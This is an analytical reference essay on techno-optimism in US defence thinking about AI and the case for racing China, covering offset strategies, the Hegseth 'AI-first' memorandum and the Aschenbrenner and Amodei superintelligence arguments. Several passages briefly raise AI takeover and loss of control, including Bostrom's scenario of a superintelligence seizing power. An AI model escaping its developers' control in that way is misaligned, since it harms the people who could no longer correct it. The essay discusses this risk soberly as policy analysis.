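# Techno-optimism in US national security thinking about AI, and how it shapes views of competition with China

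## What techno-optimism means in defence thinking

In writing about defence, techno-optimism is the expectation that a new technology will soon work as promised and bring a large military or strategic advantage. Many US officials, analysts and technology companies now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the military balance, and they conclude that their country is in a race with China that it must win. Rogers (2019) already called this idea "something of an axiom" among officials and analysts in *Have Strategists Drunk the “AI Race” Kool-Aid?*.

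Someone can expect a great deal from AI without supporting a race to develop it. Supporting a race also depends on beliefs about how long a lead would last, what China intends and whether moving fast is safe, and people who agree about the technology often disagree on these questions.

### The definition, and two beliefs close to it

*Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* (Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, 2020) describes optimism in defence as the presumption that a new technology differs in kind from earlier ones, will have a devastating effect, and will decide wars, especially if it surprises the enemy. This presumption can be right, and nuclear weapons come close to fitting it, so the error needs a separate term. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin (2026) uses "excessive technological optimism" to mean a tendency to ignore or play down information that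 would moderate claims of future success. He traces this tendency to psychology, military culture and competition for budgets, but grants that without some optimism no new technology would reach the troops.

Techno-optimists can be right about what a technology will do but wrong about how soon. Lin cites Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable GPS receiver weighed eight kilograms and was awkward to use. Today GPS is part of nearly every vehicle and weapon that the US military moves or fires. An officer who in 1990 expected GPS to transform warfare would have been right, but would have expected the change too early.

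Technological determinism differs from techno-optimism in holding that technology, more than politics or organisation, decides how wars and rivalries turn out. Walton (2019), in *Technological Determinism(s) and the Study of War*, warns that military historians can slip into this view without noticing. The historian Trevor Dupuy rejected it. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, he thought technology was as important as ever but did not believe it had decided success or failure on the battlefield, with the possible exception of the hydrogen bomb.

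Critics of determinism usually emphasise adoption, which means putting a technology to effective use across a military or an economy, rather than inventing it. Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented it in 1918 and thought of it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, but the Japanese and US navies used the same technology as a moving airfield and changed naval war.

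A planner can thus be an optimist without being a determinist, by expecting a new system to help a great deal if the army reorganises around it. Someone who believes that machines decide wars can also be a pessimist, if they think the enemy has better machines. Optimism and determinism tend to appear together in discussions of AI. Vladimir Putin expressed both in a 2017 remark, quoted by Horowitz, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

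The third belief is that technology is good for humanity, which is what most people outside defence mean by "techno-optimism". Its best-known recent statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, calls AI a "universal problem solver", and argues that slowing it down would cause deaths. His subject is human welfare. A general can expect AI to sink an enemy fleet without having any view on whether it benefits humanity, or even while thinking the world would be better off if nobody had invented it.

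The two optimisms overlap in places. In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner picks out the one paragraph Andreessen gives to international relations, which claims that military strength comes from technological strength and that a technologically strong America is a force for good. An essay from Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, likewise presents backing companies that serve the national interest as a strategy, and describes technology as the backbone of world order. For these writers, good results depend on who holds the technology, which is already close to an argument about China.

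### Where the American habit comes from

The strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken, whom Lin quotes, says reliance on advanced technology has been "a central pillar of the American Way of War" since at least the Second World War, and that no other nation in recent history has emphasized it more. The main examples are three US offset strategies, which were plans to make up for a rival's larger forces with better technology.

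The first was a response to a shortage of soldiers. By 1947 the United States had cut its armed forces by about 85 percent, and the Soviet Union had not made similar cuts. In the 1950s Washington chose to rely on nuclear weapons, and on the bombers and missiles that carried them, instead of matching the size of Soviet forces. Under the doctrine of massive retaliation, it threatened a nuclear response to aggression. The threat was believable while the United States had far more deliverable weapons than the Soviet Union. It became much less believable in the 1960s, as the Soviet arsenal grew and each country became able to destroy the other.

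US planners then looked for a conventional way to stop massed Soviet tanks. In the 1970s and 1980s they developed precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft, better sensors and the networks to connect them. These weapons were never used against the Soviet army in Europe, but in 1991 the US-led coalition used them against Iraq's army, which had modelled itself on the Soviet one. The coalition drove it out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign and suffered very few losses.

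The Gulf War convinced many in Washington that the method worked, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. At an event summarised in Brookings' *Technology and the third offset foster innovation*, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, reminded his audience that the American advantage had been over small regional powers. In 2003 a more mature version of the same methods defeated Iraq's regular forces in about three weeks, but Lin says the insurgency that followed showed that battlefield technology could not achieve the war's political goals. China's military had been watching, and Regens and colleagues describe it seeing in real time how far behind it was. According to Lin, it then built a force meant to keep US ships, especially carriers, far from the Chinese coast.

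That response is the background to the third offset. Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014 as part of a Defense Innovation Initiative, though NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, credits the idea to Work. In *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*, Cronk (2015) reports that Work justified it to a London audience by saying that the American "margin of technological superiority" was eroding. According to the Department of Defense transcript, when a moderator at the Reagan Defense Forum asked Work for a quick definition of the third offset, he began with the wars his department had been worrying about in 2013, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

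Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* lists autonomy, AI and the links between people and machines among the plan's key technologies. Work expected them to speed up the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, and he insisted that they would strengthen human control of forces, not replace it. He also thought the situation was harder than before. The earlier offsets had a single opponent, the Soviet Union, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Different This Time* lists time pressure first among the differences he named. Lin finds this third plan less well defined than the other two.

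AI is an odd centrepiece for an offset because it is not a weapon. Horowitz compares it with electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that goes into many others. A military can use it to steer drones and vehicles, interpret information such as drone video, and help commanders run a battle. Optimists see this range of uses as an advantage over a single-purpose weapon such as a rail gun. The newer defence-technology firms, which are privately financed and sell software-led military systems, make this argument most strongly. According to Lin, they see AI as a way to organise the weapons a military already has, much as the shipping container reorganised ships, cranes and trucks. Lin himself thinks AI has too many uses for a general verdict to be possible, and that the value of each use has to be demonstrated separately.

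Some scholars regard techno-optimism as a mistake altogether. *War and Technology* (2007), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, argues that technology shapes war no more today than it ever did. It calls the opposite view a form of hubris that matters especially to the American way of war.

### The four premises

People expect different things from different kinds of AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. Some people expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the owner could impose its will on every rival. In 2018, Horowitz left that possibility aside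 and wrote about narrow systems, which do one task, because experts could not agree whether AGI was fairly near or centuries away. The argument for racing now takes two forms, one about building better military software and the other about reaching the most powerful AI first.

Both versions rest on the same four premises. The reconstruction is this reference's own.

1. AI gives a large military advantage. This is techno-optimism in the strict sense. Gen. James Rainey, as head of the US Army's Futures Command, compared the present change to the nuclear arms race and perhaps the Industrial Revolution.
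2. A lead lasts long enough to use. An advantage that China can copy in a few months buys little. Strategists speak of the fallacy of the last move, the mistaken belief that one new weapon will give a permanent advantage because the rival will not answer it.
3. China is trying to get there first. This is a claim about intentions in Beijing. If China wants something else from AI, such as economic growth, the United States may have more time than it thinks.
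4. Moving faster is safer than restraint. The danger of coming second has to outweigh the dangers of hurrying, including accidents and the effect on China's own behaviour.

Two terms from international relations are relevant to the last two premises. In an arms race, strictly defined, rivals respond to each other by building up weapons faster than normal, though people often use the phrase for any technological competition. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. If the United States and China are in a security dilemma over AI, rapid American development may help push China to speed up, which would then justify the American rush.

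Rejecting any one of the premises weakens the case for hurrying, though there may be other reasons to build the technology. The belief that AI will give a large advantage comes from optimism about the technology, and the most hopeful also believe the advantage will last. What China wants and whether speed is safe are political questions.

An invented example shows how easily a professional can move through all four. A planner on a US staff in the Pacific runs an exercise with software that reads satellite images and proposes targets. Her team finishes in ten minutes a job that used to take three hours, and she reports, correctly, that the software works. Her superiors have asked for speed; Work told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the aim went beyond faster decisions to "achieving effects on the battlefield faster". So she adds that a headquarters this quick would beat a slower one, although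 nobody in the exercise jammed her data links or set out decoys. She reasons that if US forces have the software two years before China's, an invasion of Taiwan would fail in those two years. She also reasons that Chinese officers can see this and must be hurrying, so another year of tests would only help them. She recommends fielding the software at once, although the exercise measured only how long the job took and produced no evidence about China.

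### Who wants to race

*The Faultline Between Futurists and Traditionalists in National Security* (Meyers and Jackson, 2021) divides the debate about AI and China into two camps. "Futurists" think victory over China depends on technological dominance. "Traditionalists" think the effects of new technology are overstated, and treat dominance as only one means to security, prosperity and freedom. A reply in War on the Rocks rejected the "futurist" label, arguing that technology is an instrument of national power that both strengthens and depends on the others, so paying close attention to it does not make someone a blinkered futurist.

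The split sorts people by how powerful they expect AI to be. It doesn't account for whether they expect AI's makers to keep control of it, which changes the advice they give.

| How powerful will AI be? | Its makers will keep control | Its makers may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming: superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage | Usually for racing, since the first to arrive sets the terms. Some are against, fearing that a rival about to lose would strike first. | Usually against racing, since the winner loses too. Some are for it, trusting US developers to take more care than Chinese ones. |
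| Large, but rivals can answer it | For fast adoption across the forces; the fear is to invent the technology and use it badly, as Britain did with the carrier. | For competing, but fielding only what has passed hard tests. |
| Modest: one tool among many | For proven weapons and training; little reason to race. | Against hurried purchases, since a small gain does not justify the risk of failures. |

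Andreessen belongs in the upper left. He foresees an "intelligence takeoff" and insists that people will always be the masters of technology, so he sees delay as the danger. Horowitz illustrates the fear in the upper right by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written that a superintelligent system could plausibly take over the world and perhaps eliminate humans as an unintended consequence of its programming. Someone who shares this fear may expect more from AI than most generals do, and may for that reason want both the United States and China to slow down. Someone else with the same fear may decide that somebody will build the system anyway and that it had better be the United States.

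Rogers opposes the race because he expects it to wear down the social fabric and democratic oversight of the societies that take part, a concern that neither question covers. He accepts that AI may have significant uses on the battlefield, but he wants governments to slow its development so that their citizens can understand what they are committing to.

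## The case for racing to lead in military AI

Administrations of both parties have held that the United States must lead in military AI and hurry to do so, and the defence-technology firms agree. Their case is about better military software and does not depend on AGI. They argue that AI shortens the time between noticing a target and hitting it, and that the side that decides faster wins. They add that China is investing heavily in AI and can direct its companies to help its military, and that a country that starts late will not be able to catch up.

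### Why deciding faster should win

In 2018 Congress created an advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, to study what AI would mean for national security. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 report, explains how AI would speed up military operations. At present, data from a sensor passes through a series of people before it reaches a ship, aircraft or gun that can fire. Software can take over some of those steps. The commissioners expected that it could later combine data from many sensors and send it to many people and weapons at once. They also expected AI to identify targets more accurately and reduce unintended damage.

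Supporters expect large gains from faster targeting, and a hypothetical case shows why. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in place for twenty minutes after firing. A force that needs thirty minutes to find it, verify it, choose a weapon and strike will always be too late, but a force that needs fifteen can destroy it. Halving the time therefore does far more than double the results. The gain depends, however, on which step is slow. If the weapon alone takes twenty-five minutes to reach the target, faster analysis won't get it there before the launcher moves.

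Speed also matters to the side under attack. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* warned that people without AI could not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, and called trying to do so "an invitation to disaster". This is perhaps the hardest part of the case to dismiss, because a military might need AI just to avoid losing to an enemy that has it, even if AI gives no one a lasting lead.

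Other supporters claim AI can do much more than help hit a launcher. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, says that commanders who combine data from sensors, satellites and public sources faster than their enemies gain "a decisive advantage". But a war also depends on ammunition, geography and what each side is willing to lose, and quick decisions can be bad ones. The commissioners were more careful, writing that no single weapon or technology would settle AI-enabled warfare, and that a military with good AI would still be at a disadvantage if it kept its old ways of fighting.

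### From a warning to an order

The argument began as a warning from people who could advise the government but not set policy. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of a Pentagon advisory board on innovation, spoke at a conference on AI and security. He said that under China's recently published national AI strategy, the country would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030, according to the transcript from the think tank that hosted him, the Center for a New American Security (2017). Schmidt compared the moment with the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which led Washington to create NASA. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research, and visas for talented foreigners, including Iranians.

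Robert Work, who had by then left the Pentagon, agreed with him. When reporters asked whether the country would make such an effort without a shock like Sputnik, Work said, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind" (Breaking Defense, *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*, 2017).

Breaking Defense reported that Schmidt expected China to draw level in about five years and then pass the United States "extremely quickly". In the transcript, he makes a milder prediction, saying that China will catch up extremely quickly and may be at the same level in five years, but that he finds it hard to see China ahead by then. When a State Department official asked about an AI arms race, Schmidt resisted the term, saying that China's plans concerned him but did not necessarily make it an arms race. He dwelt on dull military uses, such as watching hours of video and retyping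 data from one screen into another. He assumed that China would do roughly what it had announced, and that the American government could respond if it chose to.

Schmidt then chaired the national commission, with Work as vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell computing services to the government. In 2021 the commission reported that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It warned that China could take the lead in AI within a decade, and that the US armed forces could lose their technical edge in the same period unless they adopted AI faster. The commission wanted the forces to be ready for AI by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure, quicker purchasing and staff who understood the technology. It also wanted civilian funding for AI research to double every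 year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

The commissioners thought rapid adoption depended on reliability. If AI systems often failed, they reasoned, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. So they asked for better testing along with faster adoption, and for talks with rivals about how AI might affect a crisis. But they also told senior officials to accept more uncertainty and risk when pursuing new technology.

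Joe Biden turned some of these ideas into instructions in his administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He warned that the United States risked losing ground to strategic competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". He assumed that recent progress would continue, because algorithms and chips were still improving and investment and training data were still growing. He also thought that, without supportive government policies, American developers might soon be unable to match their competitors' spending on research. He told the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to help bring in foreign specialists, and gave intelligence officials and other agencies 180 days to identify where a foreign power could disrupt the AI supply chain. Like the commissioners, Biden treated safeguards as part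 of leading, and the memorandum made the government's AI Safety Institute responsible for testing frontier models, with their developers' consent, before and after release.

Donald Trump's administration kept the goal of leadership but relied more on private industry to reach it. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) says the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. American Global Strategies quotes the plan's main assumption, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If that is right, anything that helps American AI companies grow also helps the military, and cutting regulation becomes a form of defence policy. The plan's official web page lists removing red tape alongside adopting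 AI in the Department of Defense. It also lists research on making AI easier to understand and control, so the plan did not simply set safety aside. Its military measures included a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, set deadlines for acting on this argument in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, reasoning that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He also cites "the AI arms race" as the reason that systems need parts that are easy to replace. Schmidt had resisted the term in 2017, but Hegseth treats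 the arms race as a settled fact and offers no evidence of one in the strict sense.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to show the rest of the department how fast it can move. Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite combat units and technology developers find and test new ways to fight with AI and against it |
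| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Better AI-enabled simulation, to keep ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on changing pressure instead of fixed positions |
| GenAI.mil | Three million civilian and military staff get leading American AI models |
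| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on administrative work |

Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration. Every military department and combatant command had thirty days to name at least three more projects that would follow the same approach. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within thirty days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. When the department's AI office requested data, officials who refused had to justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI faced a review of their funding. Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use".

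The memorandum differs most from the earlier documents in how it treats caution. The 2021 commissioners thought testing would make adoption possible. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where his officials must remove "blockers", and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to do what its makers intend. Whatever he meant, his instruction is close to the fourth premise, that moving faster is safer than restraint, and he does not argue for it.

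He gives reasons to think the United States can win. It has more computing power, better models, deep capital markets and inventive entrepreneurs, and it has data from two decades of military and intelligence operations that, he says, no other military can replicate. The data may be a smaller advantage than it sounds, because much of the fighting in those decades was against insurgents, who had no navy, few missiles and little ability to jam American communications.

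The department issued the memorandum and two others on the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, in which he said the country was "done running a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) finds that the strategy rests on a single premise, that the side that learns and fields fastest wins. On that reading, getting a good model to the troops first matters more than having the best one.

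Funding has been a weak point. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that Washington calls AI a security imperative while trimming the agencies and funds needed to act on that. Some money was available, since Hegseth had named sources including a reserve fund and the One Big Beautiful Bill, the administration's large 2025 budget law. But the article's criticism suggests that other parts of the government did not share his urgency.

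### China, and the cost of starting late

Hegseth refers to adversaries in the memorandum without naming China, but others who make the case do name it. The Cipher Brief cites the March 2026 threat assessment, in which the US intelligence community called China the most capable competitor in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030.

Supporters add that China's government can make its companies cooperate. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States would have to pass a bill first. That is an exaggeration, since the Pentagon already buys AI from private companies and signed a $200 million contract with the AI developer Anthropic in July 2025. But an American company can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic later did over autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.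 American Global Strategies agrees that Beijing directs private innovation from the top down, but lists heavy state control among China's weaknesses and says that Chinese industry is, paradoxically, very lightly regulated. These points may all be right, in which case government direction helps China in some ways and holds it back in others.

Two main arguments support the belief that a military that starts late on AI cannot catch up. The first is that advances in AI build on themselves and give significant advantages to whoever moves first, as the commissioners wrote in 2021. The second is that armed forces take years to absorb AI, according to The Cipher Brief. It puts open Chinese models roughly three to six months behind the best American ones, and the research group Epoch AI estimates nearer seven, so a lead in models is worth little by itself. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence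 official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has better access to operational data and connects them to command systems. A military that puts off this work could fall years behind even if its country's laboratories stay ahead.

The record since 2017 only partly supports the case for racing. Schmidt was worried because China was catching up quickly, which suggests that a country can sometimes recover from a late start. Supporters can plausibly reply that copying a model is easier than reorganising an army, but that would make slow adoption the danger, rather than losing the race to invent. Schmidt also said China planned to be better than the United States by 2025, yet in 2026 its publicly known models were still somewhat behind. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, warned in The Cipher Brief that China also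 has models it does not release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

### What the defence-technology firms add

If fast adoption decides the contest, military procurement matters a great deal. Schmidt complained in 2017 that the Pentagon took five to thirty years to get from a specification to a delivered system. He guessed that people would found new companies closer to the military's mission and values. Many such companies now exist, and they say the older contractors are slow because of how the government pays them. Lin, who doubts parts of their argument, sets it out in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*.

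The older contractors often work under cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee. The newer firms say this rewards delay and complexity, because the company loses little when a project runs late. They prefer to raise private capital, build a product before the government orders it, and sell it ready for use. If the product fails, their investors lose money. The government can see it working before buying, and the firm has a strong reason to finish.

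Hegseth's claim that the fastest learner wins has a commercial version, in which a firm's first product only needs to be good enough to be useful. Soldiers try it and report what went wrong, and the firm sends out improved software, in principle within weeks. If an enemy learns to jam a drone's radio link, the firm might change how the drone navigates a few weeks later. With older equipment, the same change could require a new contract and years of work.

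The firms also want the military to buy cheap systems in large numbers. If a hypothetical $20,000 drone takes a $1 million missile to shoot down, the defender spends fifty times as much as the attacker on each interception and may run out of missiles first. American Global Strategies notes that the Department of War has had to spend heavily on defences against drones and that US forces are still "unacceptably vulnerable" to them. Commanders can also risk losing cheap drones, so they can send them to places too dangerous for crewed aircraft.

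The firms point to Ukraine as proof. Ukrainian forces have used inexpensive drones to find Russian tanks, then destroyed the tanks with cheap artillery or with loitering munitions, which are small flying bombs that circle until they find a target. The drones made the same guns much more useful. Lin reports that critics say these successes also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and operators with hard-earned experience, none of which a start-up can sell along with its drones. He adds that nobody has yet shown that the firms' methods work for the largest programs, where secrecy, certification and testing rules slow everyone down.

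Ukraine also illustrates why the firms see AI as a way to organise existing weapons. The firms distinguish technologies that do this from physical weapons, such as lasers, hypersonic missiles and rail guns (which use electricity to fire projectiles). A physical weapon's value depends on things like range and destructive power, and physics limits how far engineers can improve it. The US Navy cancelled its rail gun in 2021 partly because the barrels wore out too fast. The assembly line, by contrast, transformed factories by changing the order and timing of the work, without new machines or tools.

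The firms count AI as an organising technology because it works on information, which nearly every weapon and every headquarters uses. The US Air Force has software that predicts when parts will fail on more than 3,000 aircraft, which can keep more of them ready to fly without new purchases. Once a program works, another copy costs very little, and improving the program doesn't require a new factory. Lin cites a comparison with electricity by Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defence. Electricity's main military value came from radios, radar, satellites and everything else that runs on it, rather than from electrocuting enemy soldiers. Supporters think that people who look for a single decisive AI weapon miss nearly all of AI's importance, just as they would if they judged electricity only as a weapon.

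The two groups overlap in practice, as Lin says. A drone swarm needs batteries, explosives and factories as well as good software, and a force with twenty missiles gains little from software that finds a hundred targets an hour.

### The reply to the charge of hype

Supporters can fairly tell critics who think they expect too much of AI that expecting too little can also lose a war. Many people doubted GPS in the 1970s, and in 1977 Congress's auditors criticised the program because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. The criticism was accurate, but it would have been a bad reason to stop, because few people can say what they need from a technology they have never used. According to Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department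 has made this kind of mistake with AI by historically deploying too little of it.

The reply is stronger when supporters compare the harm of buying too much AI (C) with the harm of losing a war for lack of it (L). If p is the probability that AI turns out to be decisive, hurrying makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. If losing the war would be twenty times as bad as wasting the money, that is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Someone can therefore think AI is probably overrated and still want the military to rush.

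This reasoning has two weak points. First, it would justify rushing into almost any weapon that someone called decisive, including the rail gun, on which the navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years. Supporters can answer that AI has many uses and does not depend on any one of them succeeding. The second is harder to answer. In the calculation, the worst result of hurrying is wasted money. If hurrying can also cause a serious accident, take money from weapons that work, or make a war more likely, then C could be nearly as large as L, and a 5 percent chance that AI is decisive would no longer justify hurrying.

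## The case for reaching the most powerful AI before China

Most people who want faster progress on military AI see it as a way to improve a country's forces, and they expect its enemies to keep improving theirs. A smaller group, many of them in or close to the AI labs, expects AGI and then superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. They think the most powerful AI would speed up all later research, so the country that had it first would keep pulling ahead and the country that came second might never catch up.

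If they are right, the laboratories, chip factories and power stations matter more than the military units that use the software. Developers may also lose control of the AI they build, a danger that targeting software hardly raises. The argument spread quickly in Washington, and in November 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

### Aschenbrenner's argument, from automated research to a settlement

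Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. It begins with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. He estimates that at least half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which people currently have to find. A company with an automated researcher could run a great many copies of it day and night. The copies would build a better system, which would be better at research, and so on. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion and thinks it could take AI from roughly human level to well beyond it in months.

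The new systems would then work on weapons, robots and factories. Aschenbrenner expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result with the Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers over Iraq but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

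His comparison assumes that if one side is L years ahead and technology moves s times faster than usual, the gap equals L × s years of ordinary progress. At ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, while a six-month lead equals five years.

The value of s, the overall speedup, is the doubtful part, because research is only one stage in making a weapon. Suppose a missile takes one year to design and three to build and test. If AI cuts the design work to a week, the project still takes slightly more than three years, and s is only about 1.3. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down, but argues that robots would automate the factories as well.

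He also claims that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. He doesn't show that any of this would work. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can't support his claim about nuclear deterrence.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind but could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously. In the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also make usable AI chips, though he estimated that they gave two to three times less performance for the money. Above all, he wrote, security at the American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained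 model. If they stole an automated researcher, China could start an intelligence explosion of its own, so he wanted the laboratories locked down at once.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be well ahead partly so that it has time to slow down. He argues that with a lead of only two months, each side would rush through the most dangerous period for fear of the other. With a lead of two years, American developers could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that they still controlled their systems, and would still finish first.

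He doubts that a treaty could do the same job. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that secretly broke the treaty could win before anyone stopped it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on who could build such systems.

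The plan assumes that researchers can learn to control superintelligence if they have enough time. If they can't, two more years would only delay the loss of control. It also assumes that China will race hard once it understands the stakes, then accept terms when it sees that it has lost. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the period in between would be dangerous, with "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and he hopes an early enough offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But to accept the offer, Beijing would have to trust a promise it could not enforce, from a rival that, on his account, would soon be able to disarm it.

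### Amodei's coalition, and why he wants to control chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do, especially in medicine. In a passage on international politics, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually prefer accepting the same bargain to competing.

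Aschenbrenner would wait until the race was nearly over before offering to share AI's benefits, while Amodei would make that offer earlier, to help win the race. Amodei's plan therefore depends on other countries wanting what the coalition has to share. Both expect China to bargain from weakness, but Amodei's plan would give China several years when it could build its own chip industry or retaliate.

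In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Many people concluded that limits on chip sales had failed, but Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called the controls "even more existentially important" than before. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that costs had been falling throughout the industry and that DeepSeek's critics and admirers had missed the earlier steps.

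80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly sixteen times China's. If both countries adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, that ratio stays the same. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They might then use it to build still better AI and make their temporary lead last, through the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes.

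An advantage in chips is better at keeping a country ahead than at preventing its rival from gaining a particular ability. As methods improve, a system that needs a vast number of chips this year may need a quarter as many next year, and China can then build it. In 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the American ones. Export controls can produce a decisive lead only if there is a major development during those months.

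Anthropic has nonetheless kept chips at the centre of its case. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In January 2026 Amodei likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, Tangermann reports in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human*. In May, while Donald Trump was visiting Beijing, Anthropic published a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, arguing that the United States mainly needed to avoid squandering an advantage the democracies already had.

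### How the laboratories came to write about China

The laboratories once described their purpose very differently. OpenAI's founders said they wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that a race in the last stages of development would leave too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first, and it did not require that project to be American.

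By early 2025, much of the industry was talking about beating China. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says Wang and other technology executives had been making the same argument for years. It also quotes Marc Andreessen, who cited the prospect of a Chinese victory as a reason to oppose safety regulation.

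In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its coming AI plan, and in March the AI companies submitted their proposals. They all wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about how it should do so.

OpenAI wrote that the American lead in AI was narrow and shrinking, and cited DeepSeek as evidence. It presented the choice as between democratic AI and AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. It asked for relief from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and Americans could not. Anthropic said powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter chip controls, better security at AI laboratories, government testing of models for national security risks, and much more electricity.

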